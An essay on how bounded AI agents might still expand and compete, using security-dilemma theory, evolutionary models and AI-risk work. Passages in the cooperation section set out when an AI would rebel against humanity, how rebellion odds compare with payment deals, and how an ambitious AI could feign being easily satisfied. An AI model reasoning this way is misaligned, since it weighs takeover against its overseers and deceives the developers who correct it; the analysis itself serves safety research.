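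### Keeping up with a rival's size

The cap exists because whatever the agent uses in the fight is deducted from the same score it is fighting over. Without that deduction, a bounded goal may set no limit on expansion. Suppose the agent is safe only while it is at least as large as its neighbour, counting land, pumps and computers together, and these holdings earn enough rent to cover their own costs. If the neighbour grows by 7% a period, the agent has to grow by 7% too. Starting from 10 pumps, it would hold about 20 after ten periods, 295 after fifty and 8,700 after a hundred. It would still own half of what the two agents hold, and it would need most of its pumps only to stay level with its neighbour.

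Upkeep restores the limit, though the agent may take a long time to reach it. If upkeep takes 0.1 points per pump each period and a full tank is worth 100 points a period, the agent has a reason to keep matching its neighbour until it owns 1,000 pumps. At 7% growth that takes 68 periods, and the agent then has a hundred times as many pumps as it started with.

General prosperity would do little to reduce this pressure to expand. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on why powerful parties might cooperate when resources become far more plentiful, argues that some wants are easy to satisfy, so extra gains soon lose their value, and that the risks of conflict make trying to take an outsized share even less attractive. This argument is sound for water but doesn't apply to relative size, because two agents cannot each be larger than the other, however much the region produces.

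### The security dilemma

Scholars of international politics have studied this problem since at least 1950, when John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for the situation in which states arm themselves out of fear and so frighten others into arming. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) set out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. The agent can set it off by storing spare pumps, because each one it stores is one fewer for the next town.

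A state that is content with what it has may still try to control land and supplies outside its borders. Jervis's partial example is Japan, which depended on imports that an enemy could cut off and pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. If some authority could have guaranteed those supplies, Japan would not have had this motive for conquest.

Expansion of this kind can lead to further expansion because each acquisition needs protecting. Once Britain held India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbour and keep hostile powers out of South Africa and later Egypt, which lay along the sea routes to India. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the generals found a new region to guard in order to protect the gateways of India, and that "those gateways are getting further and further away from India". A tank agent that buys land to protect its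 well, and then more land to protect that land, is in the same position.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions, one of which is whether attack or defence is easier. Suppose defence is easier, so that each side can offset the other's additions with half as much force. If a neighbour adds 8 units, the agent adds 4, the neighbour adds 2, and the additions keep shrinking until the two have added about 16 units in total. If attack is easier, so that it takes 1.25 units to offset each unit on the other side, the additions run 8, 10, 12.5, 15.6 and keep growing. Easy attack also rewards whoever strikes first, so a state that would rather be left alone may decide that it is too dangerous to wait.

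The other condition is whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. When they do, states that only want to keep what they have can recognise one another, and they get some warning if one of them changes its mind. For the tank agent, a bigger cistern that catches rain would threaten nobody, while a stockpile of the region's pumps could be insurance or the start of an attempt to corner the supply. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

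| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Contented states behave like aggressors; Europe before 1914 comes close | The dilemma is milder, and contented states can often all be safe; most of history |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression can succeed, but others get a warning | Contented states have no reason to arm for attack, and aggressors give themselves away |

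Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than which one actually does. Before 1914 most European governments expected a short war that the attacker would win, so they armed quickly and planned to move first. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory, and could have done so without alarming anyone.

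States can also agree to change the conditions that give them reasons to expand. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This made each country harder for the other to attack, although neither had changed its goals.

A state with nuclear weapons may not have to match a rival's size. Missiles on submarines are poor weapons against other submarines, so a side that needs only the ability to retaliate can ignore how many the other side builds. Jervis put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1% of national income, most of it spent on extra insurance. Some American strategists disagreed because they thought other countries would take a smaller arsenal as a sign of weak resolve. If they were right, matching would still be necessary. Still, the example suggests that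 a tank agent with a sealed cistern nobody could reach could let its neighbour grow by 7% a period indefinitely.

### Fear without greed

The discussion so far leaves open whether rivalry starts with the agents' situation or with some agents wanting more. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), attributed it to the situation. No authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself, and even states that only want to survive will arm and form alliances against one another. Waltz expected states mostly to guard their positions, since one that grows too strong gives the others a reason to unite against it. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), starts from the same absence of authority but argues that great powers look for chances to increase their share of power. States can never be sure of each other's intentions, so the safest state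 is one far stronger than its neighbours.

Randall Schweller objected in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*, that states would have little to fear if they all wanted only to keep what they had. In his view, their fear is reasonable because some states want more, or at least might.

A small game helps show who is right. Two tank agents have separate wells and no use for each other's water. Each can hold back or arm itself. An agent scores 100 if both hold back, 90 if it alone arms, 70 if both arm, and 0 if it holds back while the other arms and seizes its well as a precaution. Jervis uses a game with the same order of preferences, the Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. Each agent does best when both hold back. If an agent thinks its neighbour will hold back with probability p, it expects 100p from holding back and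 90p + 70(1 − p) from arming, so it should hold back only if p is above 87.5%.

If both agents are bounded and both know it, they can hold back, and neither has any reason to change. Schweller's objection is correct to that extent. But arming is also stable, because an agent that expects its neighbour to arm scores 70 by arming and 0 by holding back. An agent that knows its neighbour wants only a full tank still can't be sure what the neighbour will do, since a frightened neighbour arms too. To hold back, each has to be confident that the other isn't afraid.

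These doubts add up quickly. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its neighbour is greedy and will arm regardless. That leaves p at 95%, and the agent holds back. If it also thinks that a neighbour with modest goals has a 10% chance of arming out of fear, p falls to 85.5% and the agent arms. Neither is greedy, and most of the agent's doubt is about its neighbour's fear. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later review of Jervis's theory, describes the general result that states with compatible goals can end up competing even when they seek only security.

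This brings Schweller and Mearsheimer closer than they first appear. Schweller requires only that greedy states might exist, and Mearsheimer's states can never rule that out. They still disagree about remedies. If only the situation is to blame, reassurance should usually help, but if some states do want more, it can be disastrous. Jervis describes the British government of the 1930s treating Hitler as someone with limited grievances whom fair terms would satisfy. The Pacific bargain of 1922 also became unworkable once Japan set out to control Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. In a later article, Jervis asked whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. Gavin, in *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, recalls his astonishment at working out that the answer was no. Fear alone may therefore not explain the classic case of two powers arming against each other.

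Bounded goals can also conflict when the agents understand each other fully. If two towns each need 60 units of water a day and share a well that yields 100, they are 20 units short however open their agents are about their goals. Similarly, in the contest model each side has a limited stake and knows the other's, but still spends 25.

Where the goals are compatible, one can make restraint safer without changing anyone's mind. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the dilemma. If an insurer promised to replace most of the lost water, so that an agent caught unarmed scored 60 instead of 0, the agent would hold back whenever p was above 50%. Britain could take a relaxed view of Europe after Napoleon because the sea gave it time to react, while Austria, with strong neighbours on several sides, claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. Respect for ownership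 could also make restraint safer, and some evolutionary games suggest that it can arise without an authority to enforce it.

AI systems might be able to prove their intentions in ways that states can't. Bostrom imagines advanced agents joining an alliance permanently and verifiably, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and by using technology that controls their motivation. If this worked, it would answer Mearsheimer's worry about intentions. But Jervis points out that even perfect inspection of a state's weapons cannot guarantee what the state will want later, because leaders change. An AI's goals can also change if its developer retrains it or its owner gives it a growth target, so its neighbours would have to keep verifying them.

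### When cooperation pays better than aggression

An agent that fears its rivals can attack them, prepare for their attack or make a deal. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, examined this choice for an AI that might be able to defeat humanity but could not count on it. Omohundro's argument is most alarming when the AI is so powerful that it is sure to win. With a weaker AI, Shulman argues, an attack is less likely to succeed and the AI also has less reason to try one, because it has to compare the gamble with what cooperation would bring. If success is worth S to the AI, failure F and cooperation C, it prefers to attack only when its chance of success is greater than

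(C − F) / (S − F).

A tank agent with two pumps expects 99 points from cooperating. If seizing everything would bring it 100 points and failing would leave it with 0, attacking makes sense only if it has a 99% chance of success. Another agent gets a point for every pump it owns and could own a million after a successful takeover. If cooperation still brings it 99 points, a 0.01% chance of success is enough to make attacking worthwhile.

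Shulman used this comparison to suggest that if nobody can build reliably safe AI, developers could at least build systems whose demands for resources are easy to meet. He also suggested that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) puts prices on such a deal. It proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, whatever they want the money for. In its main example the AI's utility from wealth of w dollars is

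u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Suppose also that the AI thinks people will keep a promise to pay it with a probability of 51%. A promise worth about $394 in total is then enough to make it cooperate, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. If it trusted the promise at 90%, about $81 would do. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted the promise completely.

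The AI could be harder to satisfy. With a constant of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the price rises to about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks the work of a very capable AI would easily cover. But too much caution has a drawback, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and rivals can make payment less likely. Suppose the AI puts the chance of payment at 51% and the chance of a successful rebellion at 50%, but a second AI has a one-in-ten chance of stealing whatever people pay the first one. The first AI's chance of ending up with its money falls to 45.9%, and no sum is then large enough, because the AI's utility can never exceed 1. People would have to protect the payment as well as promise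 it, or the AI would have a reason to acquire the means to protect it.

Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs almost anything they want that developers can easily provide, such as a high score that has no effect on the deployed model, as long as nobody catches them undermining their developers. It compares such wants to hunger, which most people will break rules to relieve if they have no honest way to eat. It also says the policy could fail if the AI is almost certain that it would win against its developers, doesn't believe they will keep rewarding it, or has ambitious goals alongside the easily satisfied ones. If easily satisfied wants made up 90% of an AI's motivation, satisfying them would leave the other 10% to drive most of its behaviour, although the AI would still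 have its rewards to lose if anyone caught it.

The last failure is the most serious for Shulman's proposal, because an AI with ambitious goals has good reason to appear satisfied with little. The Redwood Research proposal describes trying its procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having preferences of its own, making it hard to know what to pay it. In one of two trials, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it completed its task.

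### Changing before selection acts

Some of the powers Bostrom describes cut back on art and play because they foresee what growth-minded rivals will eventually do to them. How soon they should cut back depends on how far behind they can safely fall. Suppose a power that spends part of its income on play grows by 5% a period, its rival grows by 7%, and the two start out the same size. The first power falls below half its rival's size after about 37 periods. If half is enough for safety, it can keep spending on play for 36 periods and then match its rival's growth. It has reason to change earlier if it doesn't know exactly where the danger begins, or if it would need time to adjust.

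Bostrom expects such changes to come quickly among digital minds. In one scenario, human minds running on computers can copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. If each period in the example lasted three days, all 37 would take less than four months.

A power that foresees trouble can look for allies instead of growing faster. Bostrom argues that coalitions in a war over resources would bid for members, so the war probably would not simply set those who care only about growth against everyone else. Some powers that value art and play could bargain their way onto the winning side. If coalition members could bind themselves permanently, those powers would be safe without having matched their rivals' growth. Bostrom calls this route costly and risky because it involves a war.

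The tank agent whose goal ends in December has less reason than any of the others to act early. A neighbour that could overrun it in ten years does not threaten this year's water, so the agent would not buy a pump to prevent that. But if the town renews the goal every December and the agent cares about the renewals, it has reason to plan for a threat ten years away.

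## When selection favours expansion and when it favours restraint

A tank agent whose goal ends in December may be right to ignore a neighbour that could overrun it in ten years. But its town will still need water after December, and by then more of the systems on offer may be copies of the neighbour. This can happen even if no agent in the region foresees or wants it. However, biologists have identified several conditions under which selection favours more restrained types over those that grow fastest or take the most.

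### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment.
3. Fitness is heritable, so parents that contribute more to the next generation tend to have offspring that do the same.

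A population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection.

The conditions don't require any particular way for offspring to come to resemble their parents. Lewontin includes cultural inheritance, so towns that copy each other's water systems would qualify. Individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

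Selection stops if any of the conditions fails. If towns drew lots every year to decide which system to install, a system's success would no longer lead to more copies of it. Selection can also bring a population to a balance at which fitness stops being heritable. Lewontin's example is a gene that helps most when an animal carries exactly one copy. The fittest parents have one copy each, but on average half of their offspring have two copies or none.

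### A gap of two percentage points

The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, describes how fast selection changes a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. A type gains share when its fitness is above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

Suppose bounded water systems increase their holdings by 5% a period and expansionist ones by 7%, and the expansionists start with 1% of the total. Average growth is then 5.02%, so the expansionists' share rises by 1% × (7% − 5.02%), or about 0.02 percentage points a period. When they hold half the total, average growth is 6% and their share rises by about half a percentage point a period. After that their share rises more slowly, because average growth gets closer to their own 7%.

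If growth compounds once a period, the ratio of expansionist to bounded holdings grows by a factor of 1.07/1.05, or about 1.019, each period. The ratio starts at 1/99, so the shares are equal after ln 99 / ln(1.07/1.05) periods, which is about 244. If the bounded systems do not grow, the shares are equal after ln 99 / ln 1.07 periods, which is about 68.

| Periods | Expansionist share if bounded types grow by 5% | Expansionist share if bounded types do not grow |
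|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 23% |
| 68 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 6.2% | 90% |
| 244 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 74% | over 99.9% |

If expansionists begin with one part in 10,000 instead of one in 100, they take only twice as long to reach an equal share, about 488 periods.

The equation leaves out luck, which matters a lot while a type is rare. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new mutation with a small advantage s, in a population of constant size, escapes extinction with a probability of only about 2s. A single newcomer with a 2% advantage would die out about 96% of the time. With a hundred separate newcomers, the chance that at least one lineage survives is 98%.

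Uneven growth can also cancel an advantage. Suppose expansionists grow by 40% in good periods and shrink by 26% in bad ones, and the two are equally common. Their average growth is 7%, but a good period and a bad one together multiply their size by only 1.40 × 0.74 = 1.036. That is compound growth of about 1.8% a period, so they lose share to a type that grows by a steady 5%. Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI populations uses compound growth as its measure of fitness.

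Fitness also depends on the surroundings, as Lewontin illustrates with experiments on RNA molecules that an enzyme copies in a test tube. The original molecule and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, a mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would make up half of the mixture after about 39 minutes. Because molecules have no goals, this expansion would come from selection alone. Without the added substance, the mutant's share would not change.

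### Losing share and losing everything

After 244 periods the bounded water systems have fallen from 99% of the total to half, yet they hold about 148,000 times as much as they started with. Bostrom distinguishes losing share from dying out, and these systems have lost share but are nowhere near dying out.

Once the environment is full, a type whose share is falling also owns fewer pumps over time. Suppose the region has room for 10,000 pumps and is full, with bounded systems owning 9,900 of them. Each period, both types add pumps at their earlier rates, and then crowding removes the same proportion of each type's pumps until 10,000 remain. The shares change as before, but the bounded systems now own about 5,000 pumps after 244 periods, about 100 after 487, and less than one after 732.

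Exponential growth eventually fills any environment. Bostrom points out that even if people spread through space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, while an unchecked population can grow exponentially.

Property rights could let agents keep what they own even as their share of the total shrinks. If courts protected the pumps that each type already owned, the bounded systems would keep their 9,900 and the expansionists would have only 100. Bostrom accepts that strict enforcement might confine the damage to resources that nobody owned at the start, but doubts that less productive agents could enforce their rights forever. Their competitors might seize the property or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour.

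Whether losing share is bad in itself depends on what the losing type wants. Bostrom thinks it would be a disaster for agents that value art, play and friendship, because others would use up resources that could have gone to those things. The tank agent already has a full tank, so a smaller share of the region's pumps matters to it only if a bigger neighbour might take the water. Growth by others can even leave the losing type with more. If the region's total rises from 100 to 1,000 while the bounded systems' share falls from 99% to 30%, their holdings rise from 99 to 300. Bostrom similarly allows that robots that own property and feel nothing could leave everyone else richer, though with a smaller share.

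A human group can increase its share of the population without taking anything from others. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that opposed birth control, in which the average woman had nine children. If every child had survived and stayed, the community would have multiplied by 4.5 each generation. Starting from one person in 10,000, it would have equalled the rest of the population in a little over six generations if the rest had stayed constant in size. Hutterite families have since become much smaller. Such growth requires a trait to keep its advantage and pass reliably to the next generation, and six generations is a long time for a custom to stay the same.

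### Why seeds leave a full field

In 1977 the biologists W. D. Hamilton and Robert May showed that selection still favours expansion when every site has an occupant and conditions never change. Kisdi (2016) calls their paper a landmark and describes its simplest case, a habitat of many small sites that each support one individual.

In a simple model, each site holds a plant that produces 100 seeds and dies. Some seeds stay where they fall and the rest blow away. A fraction p of those that blow away survive and land on other sites at random. On each site, one seed chosen at random from all those present grows into the next plant.

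If every plant keeps all its seeds at home, each lineage is sure to keep its site but can never gain another. A mutant that sends one seed away is still sure to keep its own site, because no outsiders arrive to compete with the seeds it kept, and the seed it sent might win a second site. So a mutant that disperses seeds can invade a population that never does.

Sending every seed away is not stable either, unless all the seeds survive the journey. Suppose half survive and every plant sends away all its seeds, so that each site receives about 50 seeds from elsewhere. If one plant keeps a seed at home, that seed has a 1 in 51 chance of winning the site. Had it left, it would have had a 1 in 2 chance of surviving the journey and then a 1 in 50 chance of winning a site, or 1 in 100 overall.

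The fraction of seeds that leave is stable when one more seed would help its lineage as much by staying as by leaving. If each site has T seeds on it, a seed that stays has a 1/T chance of winning the site. Winning helps its lineage only if it keeps out an outsider, since the lineage gains nothing when one sibling beats another. If outsiders make up a fraction q of the seeds on the site, the expected gain from staying is q/T. A seed that leaves survives the journey with probability p and then competes only with strangers, so the expected gain from leaving is p/T. The two gains are equal when q = p.

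The last step is to find how much dispersal makes q equal to p. If every plant sends away a fraction d of its seeds, then for each plant's worth of seeds 1 − d stay at home and pd arrive from elsewhere. Outsiders therefore make up pd/(1 − d + pd) of the seeds on a site. Setting this equal to p gives d = 1 − d + pd, so

d = 1/(2 − p).

When half the seeds sent away survive the journey, the stable fraction to send is two-thirds. Each plant then has a 50% chance of keeping its site and wins an average of 0.5 sites elsewhere, for a total of 1. A mutant that sends away half its seeds has a 60% chance of keeping its site but wins an average of 0.375 sites elsewhere, for a total of 0.975. A mutant that sends away 80% has a 37.5% chance of keeping its site and wins an average of 0.6 sites elsewhere, which also totals 0.975.

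The stable fraction of seeds sent away never falls below half, however dangerous the journey. Even if only one in ten survives, selection favours sending away 53% of all seeds.

This dispersal does not make the population larger. Every plant leaves one successor on average, just as it would if no seeds dispersed. When p is one-half, a third of all seeds die on the way. Hamilton and May noted that what is stable for individuals is worse for the population. The same logic could apply to a line of water systems whose copies all bid for one town's contract. The lineage gains nothing when one copy beats another, so a variant that sent some copies to bid in other towns would spread, even if most of those bids failed.

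The result depends on competition between siblings, and Hamilton and May conceded that their simple model probably has few close parallels in nature. Kisdi adds large sites where many plants live together. A seed that stays on a large site competes almost entirely with strangers, so q is close to 1 and leaving only adds the risk of dying on the way. In Kisdi's model, a type that never disperses can coexist stably with one that disperses a fraction of its offspring between 1/2 and Hamilton and May's 1/(2 − p).

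### The type that can live on least

Rapid growth is most useful when resources are plentiful. In work from the late 1970s and early 1980s, the ecologist David Tilman showed that when a resource is scarce, a slow-growing type can displace a fast-growing one if it can survive on less of that resource.

In the standard version of the model, a type's growth rate at resource level R is

μR/(K + R) − m.

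Each type has a maximum rate of reproduction, μ, a resource level at which it reproduces at half that rate, K, and a rate at which individuals die or wash away, m. A population stops growing when births equal losses, which happens at the resource level R* = mK/(μ − m). The type with the lowest R* wins, because it keeps growing and using up the resource after the others have started to decline.

| | Fast type | Frugal type |
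|---|---|---|
| Maximum reproduction, μ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Half-rate resource level, K | 5 | 0.5 |
| Net growth when the resource is plentiful (R = 100, m = 0.25) | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| R* when losses are low (m = 0.25) | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| R* when losses are high (m = 0.45) | 4.09 | 4.50 |

In unexploited surroundings, the fast type grows almost three times as quickly as the frugal one. The fast type begins to shrink once the two populations have drawn the resource below 1.67. The frugal type continues to grow until the resource reaches 0.50, at which level the fast type is losing about 16% of its numbers per unit of time. If deaths are frequent, however, the resource doesn't run so low, and the fast type wins even when the population has reached a steady state.

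Tilman and colleagues found this pattern in two freshwater algae that need silicate to build their cell walls. Each species could live alone on a limited supply. When the two grew together in warm water, *Synedra*, which could reduce the silicate to a lower level, displaced *Asterionella*.

The frugal type uses little per individual, but it shows no restraint towards its competitors. It multiplies until nothing else can live on what remains, and its share of the population goes to 100%. Tilman's result explains why selection may stop favouring speed, but it gives no reason to expect the winner to leave resources for others. A water system that could run on almost no electricity might take over a region this way without ever growing fast.

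### Defending without taking

Selection can favour leaving other agents' property alone when fighting over it does serious harm to the fighters. The usual model is the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed from his 1973 work with George Price. Two animals compete for a prize that adds V to the winner's fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its fitness by C. A dove retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, they are equally likely to win, so each gains (V − C)/2 on average.

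With V = 4 and C = 10, a hawk among doves earns 4 from each encounter while the doves earn 2 from each other, so hawks spread. But a hawk among hawks earns −3, while a dove among them retreats and earns 0. The population settles at 40% hawks, where both types earn 1.2.

A different strategy, which Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", does better than either. An animal using it fights for what it already holds and retreats from what others hold. Two animals using this strategy never fight each other, and each earns V/2 on average if it is the owner in half of its encounters.

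A hawk that invades such a population wins the full prize when it is the owner, because the other animal retreats. When it is the intruder, the owner fights back. Its average is therefore

V/2 + (V − C)/4.

This is less than V/2 whenever V is smaller than C.

| | Residents who respect ownership earn | An invading hawk earns |
|---|---|---|
| V = 4, C = 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| V = 12, C = 10 | 6 | 6.5 |

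A dove can't invade either, because it gets half the prize as an owner and nothing as an intruder, for an average of V/4. So respect for ownership is stable without police or courts when the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize, but hawks spread when the prize is worth more.

Speckled wood butterflies seemed to follow a rule that intruders give way to owners. In 1978 Nick Davies reported that a male already occupying a patch of sunlight always drove off an intruder within a few seconds. When Davies tricked two males into behaving as owners of the same patch, they fought about ten times as long. Later work by Alastair Stutt and Pat Willmer suggested that owners may win because sitting in the sun warms them and helps them fly better, rather than because intruders follow a rule.

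Whether an intruder respects ownership also depends on its chances of finding a territory elsewhere. Alan Grafen argued in 1987 that an animal with no territory and little chance of finding an empty one has almost nothing to lose by attacking. The value of a territory to that animal (V) is most of its future reproduction, which may well exceed the harm from losing a fight (C). A region where a few water systems own every well could therefore be less stable than one where new systems can usually find an unowned well.

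The harm from injury, C, can also change. Bostrom suggests that minds running on computers would keep backup copies in scattered places, so an accident would rarely kill them. Backups would presumably make losing a fight less harmful too. If C fell from 10 to 3 while V stayed at 4, an invading hawk would earn 2.25 while the residents earned 2, so hawks could spread through a population that had respected property. But a defeated agent might still lose its computers or contracts, which backups wouldn't protect.

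The ownership rule covers only things that already have owners, so an agent that follows it perfectly may still claim every unowned well it can reach.

### Viruses that spare their hosts

A virus that kills its hosts too quickly may have no new ones to infect. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether this could lead selection to favour restraint. They grew the bacterium *E. coli* and T4, a virus that infects it, across a large network of separate cultures, and compared migration between neighbouring cultures with migration between any cultures in the network.

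"Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when both had access to the same bacteria, but the prudent viruses produced more offspring when they had the bacteria to themselves. The prudent type dominated when migration was local, while the rapacious type evolved when migration was unrestricted.

An example with invented numbers shows why the outcome depends on migration. Suppose each culture starts with two viruses. Two prudent viruses leave 600 descendants in total, and two rapacious ones leave 300. A mixed pair also leaves 300, with 270 from the rapacious virus and 30 from the prudent one.

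| Chance that a founder shares with its own type | Average descendants of a prudent founder | Average descendants of a rapacious founder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 165 | 210 |
| 90% | 273 | 162 |

The prudent type does better once its chance of sharing a culture with its own type exceeds about 62%. Local migration raises that chance because neighbours tend to be relatives. In every mixed culture, the rapacious founder still does nine times as well as the prudent one, so restraint spreads only because some cultures send out more virus than others. *Social Bacteriophages*, a review of how viruses of bacteria interact, describes this as selection both within and between groups.

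Lewontin describes a similar case in the fungus *Aspergillus*. An abnormal particle in its cells suppresses replication of the normal version, so it becomes more common within any cell that contains both. Cells left with only the abnormal particle die, which keeps it from taking over the species. Tumours follow the same pattern in animals, as fast-dividing cells crowd out normal ones.

Theory suggests that selection favours milder strains in a fairly wide range of parasites when their hosts rarely move. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of models and tests, explains this partly through "self-shading", in which a parasite that spreads aggressively soon surrounds itself with infected hosts and has few new ones to reach. A milder parasite is more likely to have uninfected hosts nearby.

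Local migration is not always enough to favour restraint, however. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, worked with three strains of *E. coli*. One produced a poison, a second was sensitive to it and a third was resistant. The producer killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the producer. If the resistant strain grew faster, it would displace more producers. With fewer producers, the sensitive strain would recover and displace the resistant one. Growing faster could therefore leave the resistant strain with fewer descendants in the end.

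They kept the bacteria in 96-well plates, diluting each well every 12 hours and moving some bacteria between wells. Two treatments had all three strains, one with local migration between neighbouring wells and the other with migration between any wells. The third had the resistant strain alone, with local migration. Each treatment had five replicates. At the end, they took eight resistant samples from each replicate and made them compete with their common ancestor. Samples from the treatment with all three strains and local migration were significantly weaker competitors than those from either of the other treatments.

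Nahum and colleagues interpret this weakness as restrained growth. They found no significant difference in how many times the resistant cells had divided, so the restrained bacteria had not simply had less time to evolve. In a simulation, faster growth evolved when they shuffled the wells that contained only resistant cells, so that fast and slow growers no longer stayed with their own kind. A simulated resistant population split into the same patches also ended up growing faster than the restrained population when fast growth was not linked to the death of a patch. Restraint therefore needed both local migration and a penalty on the fastest-growing patches.

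The T4 virus faces that penalty automatically, because a virus that destroys its bacteria has no hosts left to infect. A water system would face a similar penalty if overpumping dried up the aquifer that its own copies depended on. But if it hoarded pumps from a national supplier, most of the shortage would fall on systems that weren't its copies, so selection would do little to favour restraint even if towns copied only their neighbours.

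Keeping relatives together favours restraint in a virus, but in Hamilton and May's model it also favours leaving home, which can undermine restraint. If selection favours variants that travel further, their movement mixes the population and lets rapacious types reach restrained groups. Which effect prevails depends on how much moving reduces fitness. In *Effect of resistant compartment on pathogen strategy in partially migratory populations*, a model of disease in migratory animals, disease became more virulent when migration reduced infected animals' fitness less.

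Differences between places can also undermine restraint. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* models many local populations that vary at random in how fast hosts move, how fast they breed, how many the area can support and how soon they lose immunity. Variation in any of these favours more virulent and infectious pathogens. Real populations vary in most of these ways, so models with identical local populations probably overstate how easily restraint persists.

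### What tips the balance

Whether expansion or restraint spreads depends mainly on how much open space there is, what conflict costs, how the population is structured and how much time selection has. For a region of water systems, the conditions would look like this:

| | Expansion spreads if | Restraint can hold if |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | New towns and unclaimed wells keep appearing | Every well has an owner and rapid growth brings no new customers |
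| Cost of conflict | A system that fails to seize a well loses little | A failed seizure costs more than the well is worth |
| Population structure | Towns copy successful systems from anywhere | Towns copy their neighbours, and overuse harms the copies nearby |
| Time | Expanding types keep their advantage for many periods | The advantage disappears early, or overuse has time to destroy the groups responsible |

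These conditions can have opposing effects. When a region has no unclaimed wells, systems have less reason to grow quickly, but newcomers also have little to lose by fighting. If designs could be copied easily between distant towns, frugal ones would spread as readily as greedy ones, but the copying would also break up the local groups in which frugal designs do well.

More time can favour expansion in one setting and restraint in another. If expansionist systems grow by 7% per period and others by 5%, an expansionist share of 1% rises only to 1.2% after ten periods. If towns change how they choose their systems by then, selection will have had almost no effect. Among viruses, selection favours restraint only if there is enough time for overuse to do its damage. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene*, a paper on engineered viruses, adds that groups must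 break up and re-form often enough that selfish mutants do not have time to invade them.

How long bounded water systems keep their majority depends on how fast the agents copy themselves. They keep it for more than two centuries if a period is a year, but lose it in about two years if a period is three days.

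## Whether selection acts on goals or only on behaviour

A region can fill with expansionist water systems even if no system changes its goal, because towns replace some systems with copies of others. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1980s about whether this kind of selection explains anything about individuals. Economists have asked the related question of whether agents that survive competition must have particular goals.

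### Explaining a population and explaining an individual

The philosopher Elliott Sober began the dispute in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He thought that natural selection explains the make-up of a population but not why any individual has its traits. He compared selection to a school that admits children to a class only if they read at a third-grade level. The rule explains why the class is full of children who read that well, but each child can read because somebody taught them.

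*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) sets out Sober's argument using two parents, one with trait G and one with trait B. Selection favours G, so only the G parent has offspring. If selection had favoured B, the G parent would have had either no offspring or offspring with G. Either way, none of its actual offspring would have had B. Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why any of them has G rather than B.

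Karen Neander objected that selection also affects which new variants appear. Suppose a water system hoards only if its design has two changes, A and B, and each copy of a system with A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining B. If only one system in the region has A and it is copied once, the chance that a hoarder appears is 0.1%. If selection has already spread A to 400 systems and each is copied once, the chance is 33%. In the second case, selection helps to create the hoarder as well as to preserve it.

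Birch's own objection is that Sober's argument wrongly assumes a cause explains an outcome only if removing that cause would have produced the alternative. Suppose leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris both keep a traveller from reaching Paris. Removing only one of these obstacles would not have got the traveller there, but both help explain the failure. On Sober's assumption, a moth's dark parents would not explain its dark colour if pale parents would have died before breeding. Birch instead proposes comparing the actual history with the most plausible one in which the alternative happened, and selection can be one of the differences between them.

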